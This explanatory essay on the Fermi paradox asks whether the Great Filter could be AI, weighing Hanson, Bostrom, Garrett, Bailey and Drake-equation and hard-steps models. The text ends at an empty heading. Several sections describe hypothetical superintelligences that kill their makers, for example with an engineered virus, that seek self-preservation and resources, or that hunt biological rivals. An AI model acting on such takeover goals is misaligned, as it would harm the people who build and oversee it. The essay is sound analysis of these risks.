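# The Great Filter and superintelligence: does the silent sky point to a filter on misaligned AI or on all AI?

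## The silent sky and the idea of a Great Filter

The Great Filter is economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes it so unlikely that dead matter gives rise to lasting life that spreads visibly through space. He introduced the idea in the 1990s to explain why astronomers see nothing out there that looks built, even though the universe is enormous and old and many of its planets had a head start of billions of years on ours. The candidates range from the chemistry of the first cells to nuclear war, and people have included artificial intelligence since at least 1996. AI is an unusual candidate because very capable machines are also the most likely way to travel between stars.

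### The silence and Fermi's question

"The silence" is shorthand for the fact that nobody has found a visible, spreading civilization or machine intelligence. Some papers call it the Fermi observation.

People have searched fairly hard for alien signals. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) reviews the most comprehensive search so far, a ten-year, $100 million programme that began in 2015. Since mid-2022, its automated system at the MeerKAT radio array in South Africa has logged about 1.2 million usable pointings. The programme's best-known candidate, a narrow drifting tone from the direction of Proxima Centauri, passed every check the team had at the time. The team then found similar signals when the telescope was pointing elsewhere, and concluded that the source was human. Most radio searches look for narrow tones like that one. *A Wideband Technosignature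 Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) instead reports a search of stars within 100 parsecs (about 326 light-years) for excess radio emission across a broad band, which also found no convincing candidates.

The silence alone is weaker evidence than it seems. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, supposes that one technological civilization arises in our Galaxy every year and each lasts a thousand years. About a thousand would exist now, the nearest probably several thousand light-years away, and today's radio searches could easily miss them all. But the same assumptions imply some ten billion civilizations over the Galaxy's history, and none of them ever took over the Earth. If one had, we would not be here with our evolutionary history intact. Crawford thinks this absence makes the puzzle hard to dismiss. The Galaxy's rocky planets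 are on average about 7 billion years old, so a civilization that developed at our pace would typically have had 2.5 billion years longer than us to get here. Crawford also rejects the idea that UFOs are the missing aliens, because there is no persuasive evidence for the link and such frequent visits would imply a crowded Galaxy, of which there is no other sign.

The puzzle is usually called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. Jones, in *Where Is Everybody?*, collected letters from the three colleagues who were at lunch with Fermi at Los Alamos when he asked where everybody was. One of them dated the lunch to the summer of 1950 by a *New Yorker* cartoon he remembered about flying saucers. Another, Herbert York, recalled that Fermi calculated that visitors should have come long ago and often, then suggested why they hadn't: interstellar flight is impossible, or nobody ever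 judges it worth the effort, or technological civilizations do not last long enough. York said his memory of these explanations was hazy. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, objects to the label. Gray argues that Fermi was asking whether interstellar travel is feasible, and that the inference from "they are not here" to "they do not exist" belongs to Michael Hart, who published it in 1975, and to Frank Tipler, who extended it. That seems fair as history.

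### Hanson's argument

Hart and Tipler drew a conclusion about aliens. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, drew one about us.

Hanson starts from the expectation that life spreads. On Earth it has filled every niche it could reach, and a few willing colonists are enough to fill a new one, even if everyone else prefers to stay home. The technology also looks feasible. Hanson thought that small, fast, self-reproducing machine intelligences might be possible within a few centuries. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Where Are They?* (2008) estimates that self-copying probes could colonize every planet in the Galaxy within a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light, and in perhaps twenty million years at a hundredth. Both periods are short compared with the billions of years that evolution takes.

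Colonists on that scale would leave marks. They might turn an asteroid belt into solar collectors, or wrap whole stars to catch the light. Yet physicists do very well at explaining the stars and galaxies we see by simple dead processes. Hanson treats this absence as a single data point and asks what has to give. His path from dead matter to visible expansion has nine steps, which he does not claim are complete:

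1. the right star system
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single cells
4. complex single cells
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. where we are now
9. a colonization explosion

Specialists have a plausible account of why each step is not especially hard. If all these accounts were right, the sky should be full of visible civilizations. We see none, so at least one account is wrong and at least one step must be very improbable.

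The steps together must be extremely improbable, because Hanson counts roughly a billion trillion stars in our past universe and none of them got to the end of the list. Eleven hurdles that each let through one candidate in a hundred, for example, would together be about enough. A step that succeeds once per galaxy would not be, because it would leave the silence of all the other galaxies unexplained. For the same reason, Hanson is dismissive of the theory that advanced aliens grow peaceful and lose interest in expansion. That may be true of some, but the theory would have to hold almost without exception, and its supporters give no reason why it should. Hanson does allow that physics might make the silence less puzzling. If travel between the stars is much slower or harder than it looks, fewer civilizations could have reached us by now, and there is less to explain.

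### Behind us or ahead of us

Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, put the argument in one line. Let N be the number of planets in the observable universe that could support life. Let p be the chance that such a planet produces a civilization at our present level, and q the chance that a civilization at our level goes on to become visible all over the observable universe. The expected number of visible civilizations is then N × p × q. We see none, which suggests that

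Npq ≲ 1

or in words, that the product is at most of order one. N is perhaps 10²², so pq can hardly be much larger than 10⁻²².

The formula leaves open which of the two chances is small. An early filter acts before a species reaches our present level and makes p small, while a late filter acts afterwards and makes q, the chance that applies to us, small. To use invented numbers, if p is 10⁻²², then q could be anything up to 1 and our prospects may be excellent. But if one suitable planet in a million gets as far as we have, q can be no more than about 10⁻¹⁶.

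This is why Bostrom hoped that space probes would find Mars sterile. Nobody can yet calculate how hard it is for life to start, but if it had started independently on two planets of the same solar system, it must have started on millions of planets across the Galaxy. The origin of life could then no longer be what keeps p small, and we would have more reason to suspect later steps, including those we have not taken yet. On this view, fossil bacteria would be bad news, and a fossil vertebrate would be much worse. Hanson points out that we would learn little if life had merely travelled from one planet to the other.

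Verendel and Häggström found that whether the inference holds depends on one's prior beliefs. They split p into the chance r that a planet gets as far as amoebas and the chance s that amoebas lead to something like us, then calculated how discovering primitive life would change the expected value of q. When they assumed that r, s and q were independent, the discovery lowered the expected value of q, as Bostrom says, under two very different prior distributions. When they instead made the three chances equal, on the idea that some universes favor complexity at every level and others at none, the discovery raised it. They consider that last assumption a bit too extreme, and it probably is. Still, alien life is bad news only to the extent that an easy early step does not suggest that later steps are easy too.

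As of September 2026, there was no concrete sign of life of any kind beyond Earth, according to Starr (2026), *Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention*. The closest candidates are from Mars. In September 2025, NASA announced a potential biosignature in a sample from a rock called Cheyava Falls. Space Daily's *In September 2025, NASA announced ...* (2026) stresses that this is not a detection of life. Organic carbon found on a Martian rock could likewise come from life or from ordinary chemistry, and only samples brought back to Earth can settle the question (Inyama, 2026, *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*).

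Bostrom gives no weight here to the fact that we evolved, because all observers will find that their own planet produced observers. Others do give it weight, and under one such approach, which Katja Grace worked out and Hanson reported in *Very Bad News*, a late filter becomes more likely.

Bostrom also argues that a late filter must destroy virtually every advanced civilization, because a single survivor could fill the Galaxy. Asteroids don't meet this condition, since some civilizations would be lucky enough to avoid them. Neither does a collapse from which a civilization recovers in a few thousand years, a very short time on a cosmic scale. Bostrom thinks the most promising candidate is a technology that nearly every civilization discovers and that nearly always leads to disaster. His list of dangers includes "Superintelligent general artificial intelligence with destructive goals", between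 nanotechnology weapons and physics experiments, but gives it no special emphasis.

### What it would mean for superintelligence to be rare

A superintelligence is an artificial system far more capable than its makers in nearly every field. It is aligned if it pursues goals its makers would endorse, and misaligned if it pursues others. Most of the makers discussed here are hypothetical aliens, so an aligned AI need not be friendly to humans or hard to detect. A species that wants to use every star within reach might build an AI with the same goal, which would be aligned but dangerous to its neighbours. A misaligned AI might have goals that never bring it near us.

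People can mean quite different things when they conclude from the silence that superintelligence is rare.

The silent sky may mean that few civilizations ever build a superintelligence. The forum post *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* argues that either few planets get as far as ours or AI is very difficult, because otherwise the universe should look different. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (Dougan, 2026) describes a gloomier version, in which populations dwindle to nothing. The machines they leave behind never become conscious, remain tools, and stop working once their owners are gone.

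The silent sky may mean that civilizations build superintelligences, but that these do not last. Whatever destroys them would have to act quickly, before they spread too far for a single disaster to reach them all.

Or they may mean that superintelligences last but stay small or hidden, in which case they need not be rare. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) places the filter at the step from industry on one planet to AI-run industry that extends itself through space. An AI that never took this step could stay on its home planet indefinitely without being noticed. Superintelligences might also hide, as in the old "zoo hypothesis", on which advanced beings deliberately leave us alone. Crawford takes this hypothesis more seriously than most explanations, but sees a weakness in it, which is that if there are many such beings, they must all follow the same rule.

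That leaves four hypotheses to compare.

- An early filter. Almost no planet reaches our level. The small p does all the work, and the silence is no evidence about AI one way or the other.
- A late filter that strikes before AI. Civilizations like ours are common enough, but war, ecological ruin, depopulation or something else ends or stalls nearly all of them before they can build a superintelligence.
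- An all-AI filter. Some cause keeps nearly every superintelligence, aligned or not, from arising, lasting or expanding. A universe in which AI is simply too hard to build belongs here.
- A misaligned-only filter. Some cause stops misaligned superintelligences and leaves aligned ones free to expand. Since we do not see any aligned ones, they would have to be extremely scarce as well.

There could be more than one filter. Bostrom notes that intelligent life might be very unlikely to arise and, once it has, very unlikely to reach the stars.

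The idea behind the misaligned-only filter is about as old as the term Great Filter. In September 1996 someone writing as Hara Ra suggested on a mailing list that the filter might lie ahead, and that AIs must be benevolent and able to contain ruthless systems "or the whole thing comes down". Hanson (1996) did not address the point about benevolence, but replied that if the filter lay ahead, our chance of starting a wave of colonization would be only 1 in 10²⁰, and we should become obsessed with finding and avoiding disasters.

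Whether the filter stops only misaligned AI or all AI makes a practical difference. If it stops only misaligned AI, a civilization that gets alignment right can pass through it. If it stops all AI, alignment might still save the civilization, but neither its people nor their machines will spread to other stars. Either filter, if strong enough, would leave the sky as empty as we find it, so we would need other evidence to tell them apart.

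## Why an AI that destroys its makers does not explain the silence

Artificial intelligence looks like an obvious late filter. Perhaps every advanced civilization invents it, it kills them all, and the sky stays quiet. The trouble is that the AI would still be there. A plague or a nuclear war leaves an empty planet behind, but a superintelligence that kills its makers has taken their place, and it may be much better at crossing space than they were. This objection is the replacement argument. It has four premises:

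1. The AI outlives its makers.
2. It has a use for more matter and energy than it can find at home.
3. It can travel between the stars.
4. If it did, we would see the results, or it would have reached the solar system before we evolved.

A machine that spreads through space counts as lasting life in Hanson's filter. If such a machine wipes out the species that built it, the planet has still passed the whole filter.

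### Where the argument came from

Hanson's 1998 essay already contained most of this argument. Some of the colonists he had in mind were machines, and his reasoning did not require their makers to be alive.

Katja Grace, whose work on late filters came up earlier, seems to have been the first to draw the conclusion about AI, in November 2010. In the same week Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, showed how little filter it takes to ruin our prospects. More than 10²⁰ visible stars have failed to produce an interstellar civilization, so the whole filter amounts to at least twenty factors of ten. If only a tenth of that lies ahead of us, two factors of ten remain, and our chance of ever starting a wave of colonization is below 1%. That makes it urgent to know what the remaining obstacle could be. Many people would answer "unfriendly AI". A comment under another early forum post, *What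 I would like the SIAI to publish*, quotes a reply to them that credits "Katja": an AI powerful enough to leave a mark on the universe can't be part of a future filter, because "we'd see the paperclips out there". (The paperclips are a stock example of a pointless goal that a superintelligence might pursue with all the matter it can reach. The SIAI was the Singularity Institute, an early organisation concerned with AI risk.)

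*SIA says AI is no big threat* argues that if humanity is about to set off an AI explosion that will remake the reachable universe, the entire filter must lie behind us. In that case, any earlier civilization that got this far would already have remade our part of the universe, which doesn't seem to have happened. So we must be roughly the first to get this far in our past light cone, the region from which light has had time to reach us. The post then strengthens the conclusion with the self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning from the fact that one exists.

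The version most people cite is *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong (UFAI stands for unfriendly AI). It takes up Hanson's parenthetical remark that the possible future disaster he was discussing "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". The post argues that if the filter lay ahead and consisted mainly of unfriendly AI, we should either see other civilizations' AIs spreading across the universe or have already been wiped out by one, and neither is the case.

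The people most worried about AI already knew this. One commenter, writing as a member of the Singularity Institute's circle, replied that its members had always thought unfriendly AI "exacerbates, and certainly does not explain" the puzzle. The argument is therefore a weak objection to their views, although people have used it as one.

### Why most goals would lead an AI outward

The first premise is nearly true by definition for a superintelligence that sets out to kill its makers. If it depended on them for electricity and spare parts, killing them would be a mistake, and a system far more capable than they are should recognize that. The premise can fail for weaker systems. For example, a military AI that accidentally starts a nuclear war may well destroy the power stations it runs on.

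The second premise needs more defence, because a machine seems to have no reason to share the urge to spread that evolution gave to living things. Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, answers with two of Bostrom's theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals share many of the same sub-goals, because these help with almost anything. The sub-goals Bailey lists are self-preservation, resources and power, better technology, and self-improvement.

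An AI can have reason to spread to other stars even if it places no value on travel itself. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips could make more of them with the iron around other stars. One whose goal is to prove theorems could use more computers, which need matter and energy. Even an AI whose only goal is to keep one object safe forever has some reason to look for distant threats and to stop anyone else from growing strong enough to become one. Hanson made a similar point about living colonists. Descendants who care only for virtual reality would still want more mass and energy for their computers, and would want to spread out so that a local disaster could not destroy everything.

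One part of Hanson's case, however, does not carry over. He expects a few willing colonists because many groups in a competitive society act on different views. A single AI that controls its planet may have no dissenters, so if it decides to stay at home, nobody leaves. The diversity has to come from the number of civilizations instead. If a million species had each built a rogue AI, with goals as varied as the orthogonality thesis allows, it would be odd if none of them had a use for a second star. Some goals, such as keeping one's own reward signal at its maximum, might be easy to satisfy at home, but nearly every rogue AI would have to end up with such a goal to explain the silence. This seems to me the weakest of the four premises, though it is still fairly strong.

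### Whether an AI could cross the distance

Hanson thought that we could nearly build slow, self-sufficient starships already if we were rich enough, and that fast self-copying probes could weigh less than a kilogram. Machines have advantages as travellers because they need no air or food and could tolerate a journey of ten thousand years.

Energy is not a serious obstacle either. A one-kilogram probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, which a large power station produces in five days. At 99.9% of the speed of light, it has about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ joules, which the same power station would take sixty years to produce. The Sun gives off that much in five billionths of a second, so an AI that had surrounded its star with solar collectors could launch enormous numbers of such probes. These figures leave out losses at launch and the energy needed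 to stop.

Stopping a probe is harder than accelerating it. In the comments on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, one participant noted that particle accelerators already reach a Lorentz factor (the ratio of a body's total energy to its energy at rest) of 7,500, while 99.9% of the speed of light takes only 22. But a probe, unlike a particle in an accelerator, has to arrive in working order. Participants suggested braking in a planet's radiation belts, but were told that a magnetic field pushes a charged probe sideways without slowing it. Someone else proposed sending a charged black hole ahead to clear the dust. Nobody did the calculations. A later commenter recalled *Eternity in Six Hours*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, as showing that sending self-copying probes to every galaxy at once is not that hard.

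The replacement argument does not require such speeds. Bostrom's slower probes, travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light, would need only about 2% of a billion-year head start to settle the Galaxy.

### What if it travels almost as fast as its own light?

The fourth premise is harder to defend if an AI expands at nearly the speed of light. Its colonists would arrive just behind the first light from their departure, so anyone still alive to look at the sky would almost always see nothing, however many such AIs there were. A commenter on the 2012 post raised this objection, and the exchange that followed is one of the better ones in this literature.

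The size of the effect is easy to calculate. If an expansion starts at distance D and travels at speed v, its light arrives after a time D/c and its colonists after D/v, where c is the speed of light. We could see it coming for

D/v − D/c

before it reached us. One can also ask what share of all the expansions whose light has reached us would not yet have arrived in person. In a simplified universe that does not itself expand, and where such AIs are equally likely to arise at any place and time, the share is 1 − (v/c)³. The results below are illustrations.

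| Speed of expansion | Warning time from 100,000 light-years away | Share of visible expansions that have not yet arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 100,000 years | 87.5% |
| 90% | about 11,000 years | 27% |
| 99% | about 1,000 years | 3% |
| 99.9% | about 100 years | 0.3% |

So the objection is right about the evidence from telescopes. An empty sky is good evidence against an AI that expands at half the speed of light, but very poor evidence against one that expands at 99.9% of it, because nearly every such expansion we could have seen would already have overrun us.

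But such AIs should also have overrun us by now. As another commenter replied, colonists who reached Earth would have prevented our observations just as surely as colonists visible from Earth would have changed them. If such AIs were common, they would have taken most of the available planets long ago, and nearly all civilizations that see an empty sky would live much earlier in the history of the universe than we do. The average rocky planet in our Galaxy is far older than Earth, and an AI travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light would cross the Galaxy in about 100,000 years. Any such AI that arose in the Galaxy more than 100,000 years ago would therefore have reached Earth by now.

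The objector still maintained that, given that we exist and have not yet built a superintelligence, we must be somewhere no wave of expansion has reached, and that the sky looks empty from there however common the waves are. That is true, but as the objector admitted, it does not explain our late arrival. How much the late arrival should count depends on what we can infer from our own existence, which is disputed. Very fast expansion weakens the evidence from astronomy, but the evidence from an Earth that nobody has touched in four billion years remains.

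*AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox*, a forum post from May 2023, accepts that unfriendly AI cannot be the filter in the normal sense, but makes an exception for an AI that travels faster than light. Such an AI could take over the whole universe in a short time, and nobody would see it coming. The post labels itself very speculative, and known physics gives us no reason to expect faster-than-light travel. The idea also makes the timing problem worse. The first such AI to appear anywhere would have ended the history of every other planet, so we would have to be living before any of them had appeared.

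### Garrett and Bailey on AI as the filter

Some researchers nevertheless propose AI as the Great Filter. The best-known case is *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* by Garrett (2024), an astronomer at Jodrell Bank. It describes two ways AI could end a civilization.

In the first, which comes before superintelligence, rival groups build AI into their weapons and defence decisions. The machines decide faster than people can follow, and a conflict grows into something like global nuclear war, which destroys both the biological civilization and its AI. In the second, which comes after superintelligence, the AI no longer needs its makers, who take up energy and space, and might get rid of them, for instance with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging with machines would save anyone, since it is hard to see what an advanced AI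 would gain from a biological partner.

A species that lived on several planets could survive the loss of one. But AI improves faster than spaceflight. Superintelligence may be decades away, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or centuries. If this is true of every civilization, nearly all of them will face the danger of superintelligence while they still live on only one planet. Garrett infers from this that a civilization lasts about 100 to 200 years once it begins to communicate by radio.

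The lifetime then goes into the Drake equation, a standard way of estimating how many civilizations are broadcasting in the Galaxy at any one time. It multiplies the rate at which suitable planets form by the fractions that develop life, intelligence and technology, and then by the lifetime L. Garrett takes the astronomical terms together as 0.1 and uses an optimistic 0.1 for the biological and technological ones. The number of civilizations is therefore

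N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L

Here N is the number of broadcasting civilizations, not the number of habitable planets as before. With L between 100 and 200 years, N is 1 or 2. Radio telescopes cover only a small patch of sky at a time, so it is not surprising that they have not found one or two civilizations in a whole galaxy.

That is a fair explanation of why we hear no radio signals from living aliens. It does not explain the rest of the silence, because the equation includes a civilization only until its makers die. The factor of 0.01 means that one new technological civilization appears every century, which over the past five billion years would make fifty million in our Galaxy. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence destroyed only one in a thousand of them. That would leave fifty thousand superintelligences with nobody to restrain them, and most would have had billions of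 years to spread. If L for a machine were a billion years, the same formula, with its factor of 0.01, would give ten million machine civilizations, before counting any colonies.

Garrett comes close to this point but does not take it up. The paper calls a post-biological civilization especially well adapted to space exploration and able to spread through the Galaxy despite long journeys and a harsh environment. It suggests that the first human probes to the nearest star might fly before the end of this century with AI on board. Yet it treats the absence of visible civilizations spanning stars or galaxies as further support for a filter that stops civilizations within a few centuries. The conclusion speaks of the demise of both the biological civilization and its post-biological successor, but only the first mechanism, war, kills both. The paper does not explain why a superintelligence that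 has disposed of its makers would die out or stay at home. Garrett's proposed remedy, settling other planets, would offer little safety from an AI that is better at space travel than the settlers. Garrett's popular article in The Conversation, *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, also leaves out the machines when it describes a threshold that keeps most life from becoming a space-faring civilization.

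Only the war in Garrett's proposal escapes the replacement argument, and it faces a different objection. *Two Types of Future Filters*, a post on Hanson's blog, argues that a disaster has to be extraordinarily thorough to count as a filter. The Earth should remain habitable for about another 1.5 billion years, so even if a war killed almost all multicellular life, evolution would probably have time to produce big brains and technology again. The war would then be only a delay. This objection is strong if such wars are a matter of bad luck, but weaker if they happen to nearly every species that reaches our stage, because the next species to evolve on the planet would build military AI too and destroy itself the same way. Garrett's proposal therefore requires AI-driven war to happen almost without exception, and always before anyone builds a superintelligence that can survive it. The paper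 argues only that such a war is possible.

Bailey, who heads the cyber intelligence and data science department at the US National Intelligence University, argues by elimination that AI could be the Great Filter. Earth should be a typical planet of its kind, so the origin of life is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Estimates of natural extinction risk are low, which leaves the dangers civilizations create for themselves. Climate change is slow enough to give a species time to respond. Nuclear weapons require rare expertise, and we have lived with them for decades. AI, by contrast, spreads easily, nobody fully understands how it produces its outputs, and it is beginning to act on goals. Bailey compares a superintelligence to a second intelligent species sharing our planet, and notes that the Neanderthals died out after modern humans arrived.

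The first step of the elimination is weak because, as Bostrom pointed out, every observer lives on a planet that produced observers, so we cannot treat Earth as a random draw from all rocky planets. The conclusion has a larger problem. Bailey relies on instrumental convergence to show that an AI would compete with its makers, but the same drive for resources would also give the AI a reason to leave its home planet. Bailey accepts this and warns that an alien AI might come to Earth for resources. The paper even suggests that the filter could be one civilization's AI, moving through space and destroying any biological rivals that reveal themselves.

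The hypothesis that a predatory AI silences other civilizations differs from the one in the title, because it requires at least one AI to have got through the filter. It might explain why we hear from no living aliens, but not why we see no trace of the predator itself. In 1998, Hanson considered predatory probes of this kind and asked why they would not also settle the systems they visited, if settling took few resources. Settling would give them more probes and deny the resources to competitors. It is hard to see why a predator that wants resources would leave almost every star alone.

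### A late filter and a rogue AI pull against each other

The replacement argument has a corollary. The formula of Verendel and Häggström makes it precise with two more letters. Keep N, the number of planets that could support life, and p, the chance that one of them gets as far as we have. Let a be the chance that a civilization at our level falls to a rogue AI, and e the chance that such an AI then expands visibly. Every expansion of this kind is something we would expect to see, so the silence suggests that

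N × p × a × e ≲ 1

If one planet in a million reaches our level, as in the earlier illustration, a × e can be at most about 10⁻¹⁶. If rogue AI destroyed half of all civilizations like ours, no more than about two in 10¹⁶ of those AIs could have gone on to expand. But if p is about 10⁻²², we might be the only civilization so far, and the formula puts no limit on a or e, so our chance of building a rogue AI that expands could be anything.

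*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* concludes that the more confident we are that the filter lies ahead, the less we should expect an expanding AI to destroy us. Conversely, the more confident we are that such an AI is the main danger, the more of the filter we should place behind us, since otherwise we would see other civilizations' AIs across the sky. One reader added that if the filter does lie ahead, some unidentified danger must be much more likely than an uncontrolled AI. Another reader called this premise a big assumption, "both uncertain and decisive", which is about right.

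None of this proves that AI is safe. *What I would like the SIAI to publish* comes close to treating it as proof, suggesting that unfriendly AI might not be the most dangerous risk because we see no paperclip-makers. But that suggestion depends on the premise that life is not unique. In the 2012 post's counterexample, a planet might have one chance in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) of producing intelligent life, which might then have only one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. The sky would then be empty, and AI would still probably kill us.

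In *When two existential risks are better than one*, the economist James Miller (2018) treats the Great Filter and an unfriendly superintelligence as two dangers, at most one of which can be real for us. Miller uses Bayesian models to show that convincing evidence for both should possibly make us more optimistic than convincing evidence for only one.

A toy example (not Miller's) shows how this can happen, though it sounds absurd. Suppose there are three equally likely possibilities: we face a late filter, a rogue AI, or neither. We have an alarm for each peril. There is a 50% chance that both alarms work, meaning each sounds exactly when its peril is real. Otherwise, each sounds at random half the time.

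Say that only the filter alarm sounds. This happens with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 if the alarms are good, and 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 if they are bad. In the second case the alarm tells us nothing, so a third of that 1/8, or 1/24, belongs to the possibility that we face neither peril. The chance that we are safe is therefore

(1/24) ÷ (1/6 + 1/8) = 1/7

or about 14%. Now say that both alarms sound. Good alarms could never do that, because the two perils exclude each other. So the alarms must be bad, we have learned nothing about either peril, and the chance that we are safe goes back up to one in three.

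The effect depends on the numbers, which are invented. If we were sure that each alarm was at least somewhat informative, hearing both could leave us worse off than hearing one. The effect also depends on the two perils excluding each other, which they do only if a rogue AI would expand. An AI that killed its makers and then stayed at home, or soon broke down, could be both the late filter and the rogue AI.

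## How much of the filter may lie before anyone builds AI

We need an AI filter to explain the silence only if many species get far enough to build AI. That depends on p, the chance that a suitable planet produces a civilization like ours.

How strongly the silent sky supports a late filter depends on how likely silence would be without one, which nobody knows. Suppose that chance were 50%. A hypothesis on which no AI ever spreads makes silence certain, so observing silence could at most double the odds in its favour. If the chance were instead one in a trillion, silence would be overwhelming evidence for some late filter, and it would matter a great deal which one.

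### Why an empty sky may be unsurprising

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the silence puzzles people mainly because they are overconfident. The usual calculation multiplies single best guesses for each factor in the Drake equation as if the guesses were exact.

Their toy example has nine factors, which multiply to give the chance that a star hosts intelligent life. If each factor is exactly 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 inhabited ones. The probability that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor could instead be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely, the average of each factor is still 0.1 and the expected number of inhabited stars is still 100. But the probability that the galaxy has none rises to 21.45%. A few low factors can make the product tiny, while other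 combinations give thousands of inhabited stars and keep the average at 100.

Published estimates show the same pattern. They put the number of detectable civilizations in our Galaxy anywhere from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% of them are above 100. Sandberg and colleagues drew a value for each factor at random from the literature, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The mean was 53 million civilizations per galaxy, but 30% of the results were below one, and 10% were so low that we would be alone in the observable universe.

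They think that these published ranges are still much too narrow, above all for the origin of life. The chance that life starts on a habitable planet is

1 − e^(−λVt)

where t is the time available, V is the volume of suitable chemical soup, and λ is the rate at which life starts per unit of volume and time. The time might be ten million years, if life needs some rare geological phase, or ten billion. The volume might be a whole ocean or a thin film in a few warm places, a difference of at least 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

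The rate is the most uncertain of the three. As an analogy, a protein that had to find its working shape by random search would need more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected those that do, but before life began there was no evolution to help. Chemistry may or may not have provided some other shortcut. Sandberg and colleagues put the total uncertainty at 200 orders of magnitude or more. They represent it with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude and a median of one origin of life per habitable planet, which is an optimistic assumption about how often alien life arises.

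With these ranges, the mean number of civilizations in the Galaxy is 27 million and the median is 0.32. The table shows the resulting probabilities that we are alone, first without the silent sky as evidence and then with different versions of that evidence.

| What we take into account | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the sky | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
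| No civilization within 18 parsecs (59 light-years) | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilization in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The silence lowers the estimates most where the uncertainty is greatest. When Sandberg and colleagues take the lack of settlement into account, the median chance that a habitable planet develops life falls from 0.64 to 3 × 10⁻³⁸, while the median lifetime of a civilization stays at about a million years. They conclude that the improbable step is probably behind us, and that the silence gives us little reason to be pessimistic about our survival. They say this conclusion would change if we narrowed the uncertainty about past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the fraction of civilizations that become detectable were radically uncertain.

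An AI filter could make that fraction radically uncertain, but the model lets it vary only between 0.01 and 1, and lets lifetimes vary between 100 years and 10 billion. If life always arises and every other factor takes the lowest value the model permits, there are still 10⁻⁵ civilizations per galaxy, far more than the 10⁻¹⁰ at which the observable universe is probably empty. The model can therefore produce an empty universe only if life is rare, and it excludes a late filter that lets through one civilization in 10¹⁶. The settlement row also assumes that detectable civilizations go on to settle the Galaxy, which an all-AI filter would prevent.

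This does not affect the claim that an empty universe is unsurprising, which requires only the uncertainty about life. But the claim that the filter is probably early depends partly on how little the model allows for a late one.

### Hard steps

Another argument for an early filter does not depend on the silent sky. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. This is odd, because the pace of evolution and the life of a star have no obvious connection. The time evolution typically needs to produce observers could be far shorter than a star's life or far longer. If it were far shorter, we should have appeared when Earth was much younger. If it were far longer, nearly every planet would run out of time, but on the rare planets where observers did appear, they would tend to appear late. Carter concluded that species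 like ours are very rare.

The hard-steps model makes this more precise. A hard step is one that takes longer on average than a planet stays habitable. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the expected time of step number m, on a planet that completes all n hard steps in its habitable lifetime H, as

mH / (n + 1)

The steps are evenly spaced, with a gap of the same length after the last one. With four hard steps and a habitable lifetime of 5.7 billion years, the last step should come after about 4.6 billion years, close to the Earth's present age. Carter thought there had been only one or two hard steps. The estimate has gone up because climate models now suggest that complex life on Earth has roughly another billion years left, while Carter expected about five. That means we arrived later in the available time than he believed.

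The even spacing of the steps shows that they were hard, but not how hard. Suppose players have an hour to roll ten sixes in a row four separate times. Nearly everyone will fail, but for the few who succeed, the four successes will be spread fairly evenly over the hour. The same would be true if the game required twenty sixes in a row, although far fewer players would win.

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues turned this into a Bayesian calculation. They assumed that each transition has a constant chance per unit of time. They then divided the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all the transitions fit into Earth's habitable lifetime, because observers could arise only on a planet where they did fit. They used a log-uniform prior for the average waiting time of each transition,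 which treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, from the doubling time of a fast bacterium to 10¹⁹ years.

They ran one version with three transitions: the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants), and intelligence. The prior gave a 16% probability that a planet like ours has less than one chance in 10²⁴ of completing all three. Taking the dates into account raised this to 70%, and lowered the probability that such a planet has a better than 1% chance from 27% to 0.2%.

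These results depend on the longest waiting time we are willing to consider, because we cannot use the dates to tell very long waits from absurdly long ones. To get even a 10% probability that intelligence has a better than one in ten chance of arising on a planet like ours, we would have to assume from the start that the average waiting time is no more than about 40 billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call this limit excessively conservative, and it is hard to see what would justify it. They also concede that the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers, would undermine their result.

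### The case that none of the steps was hard

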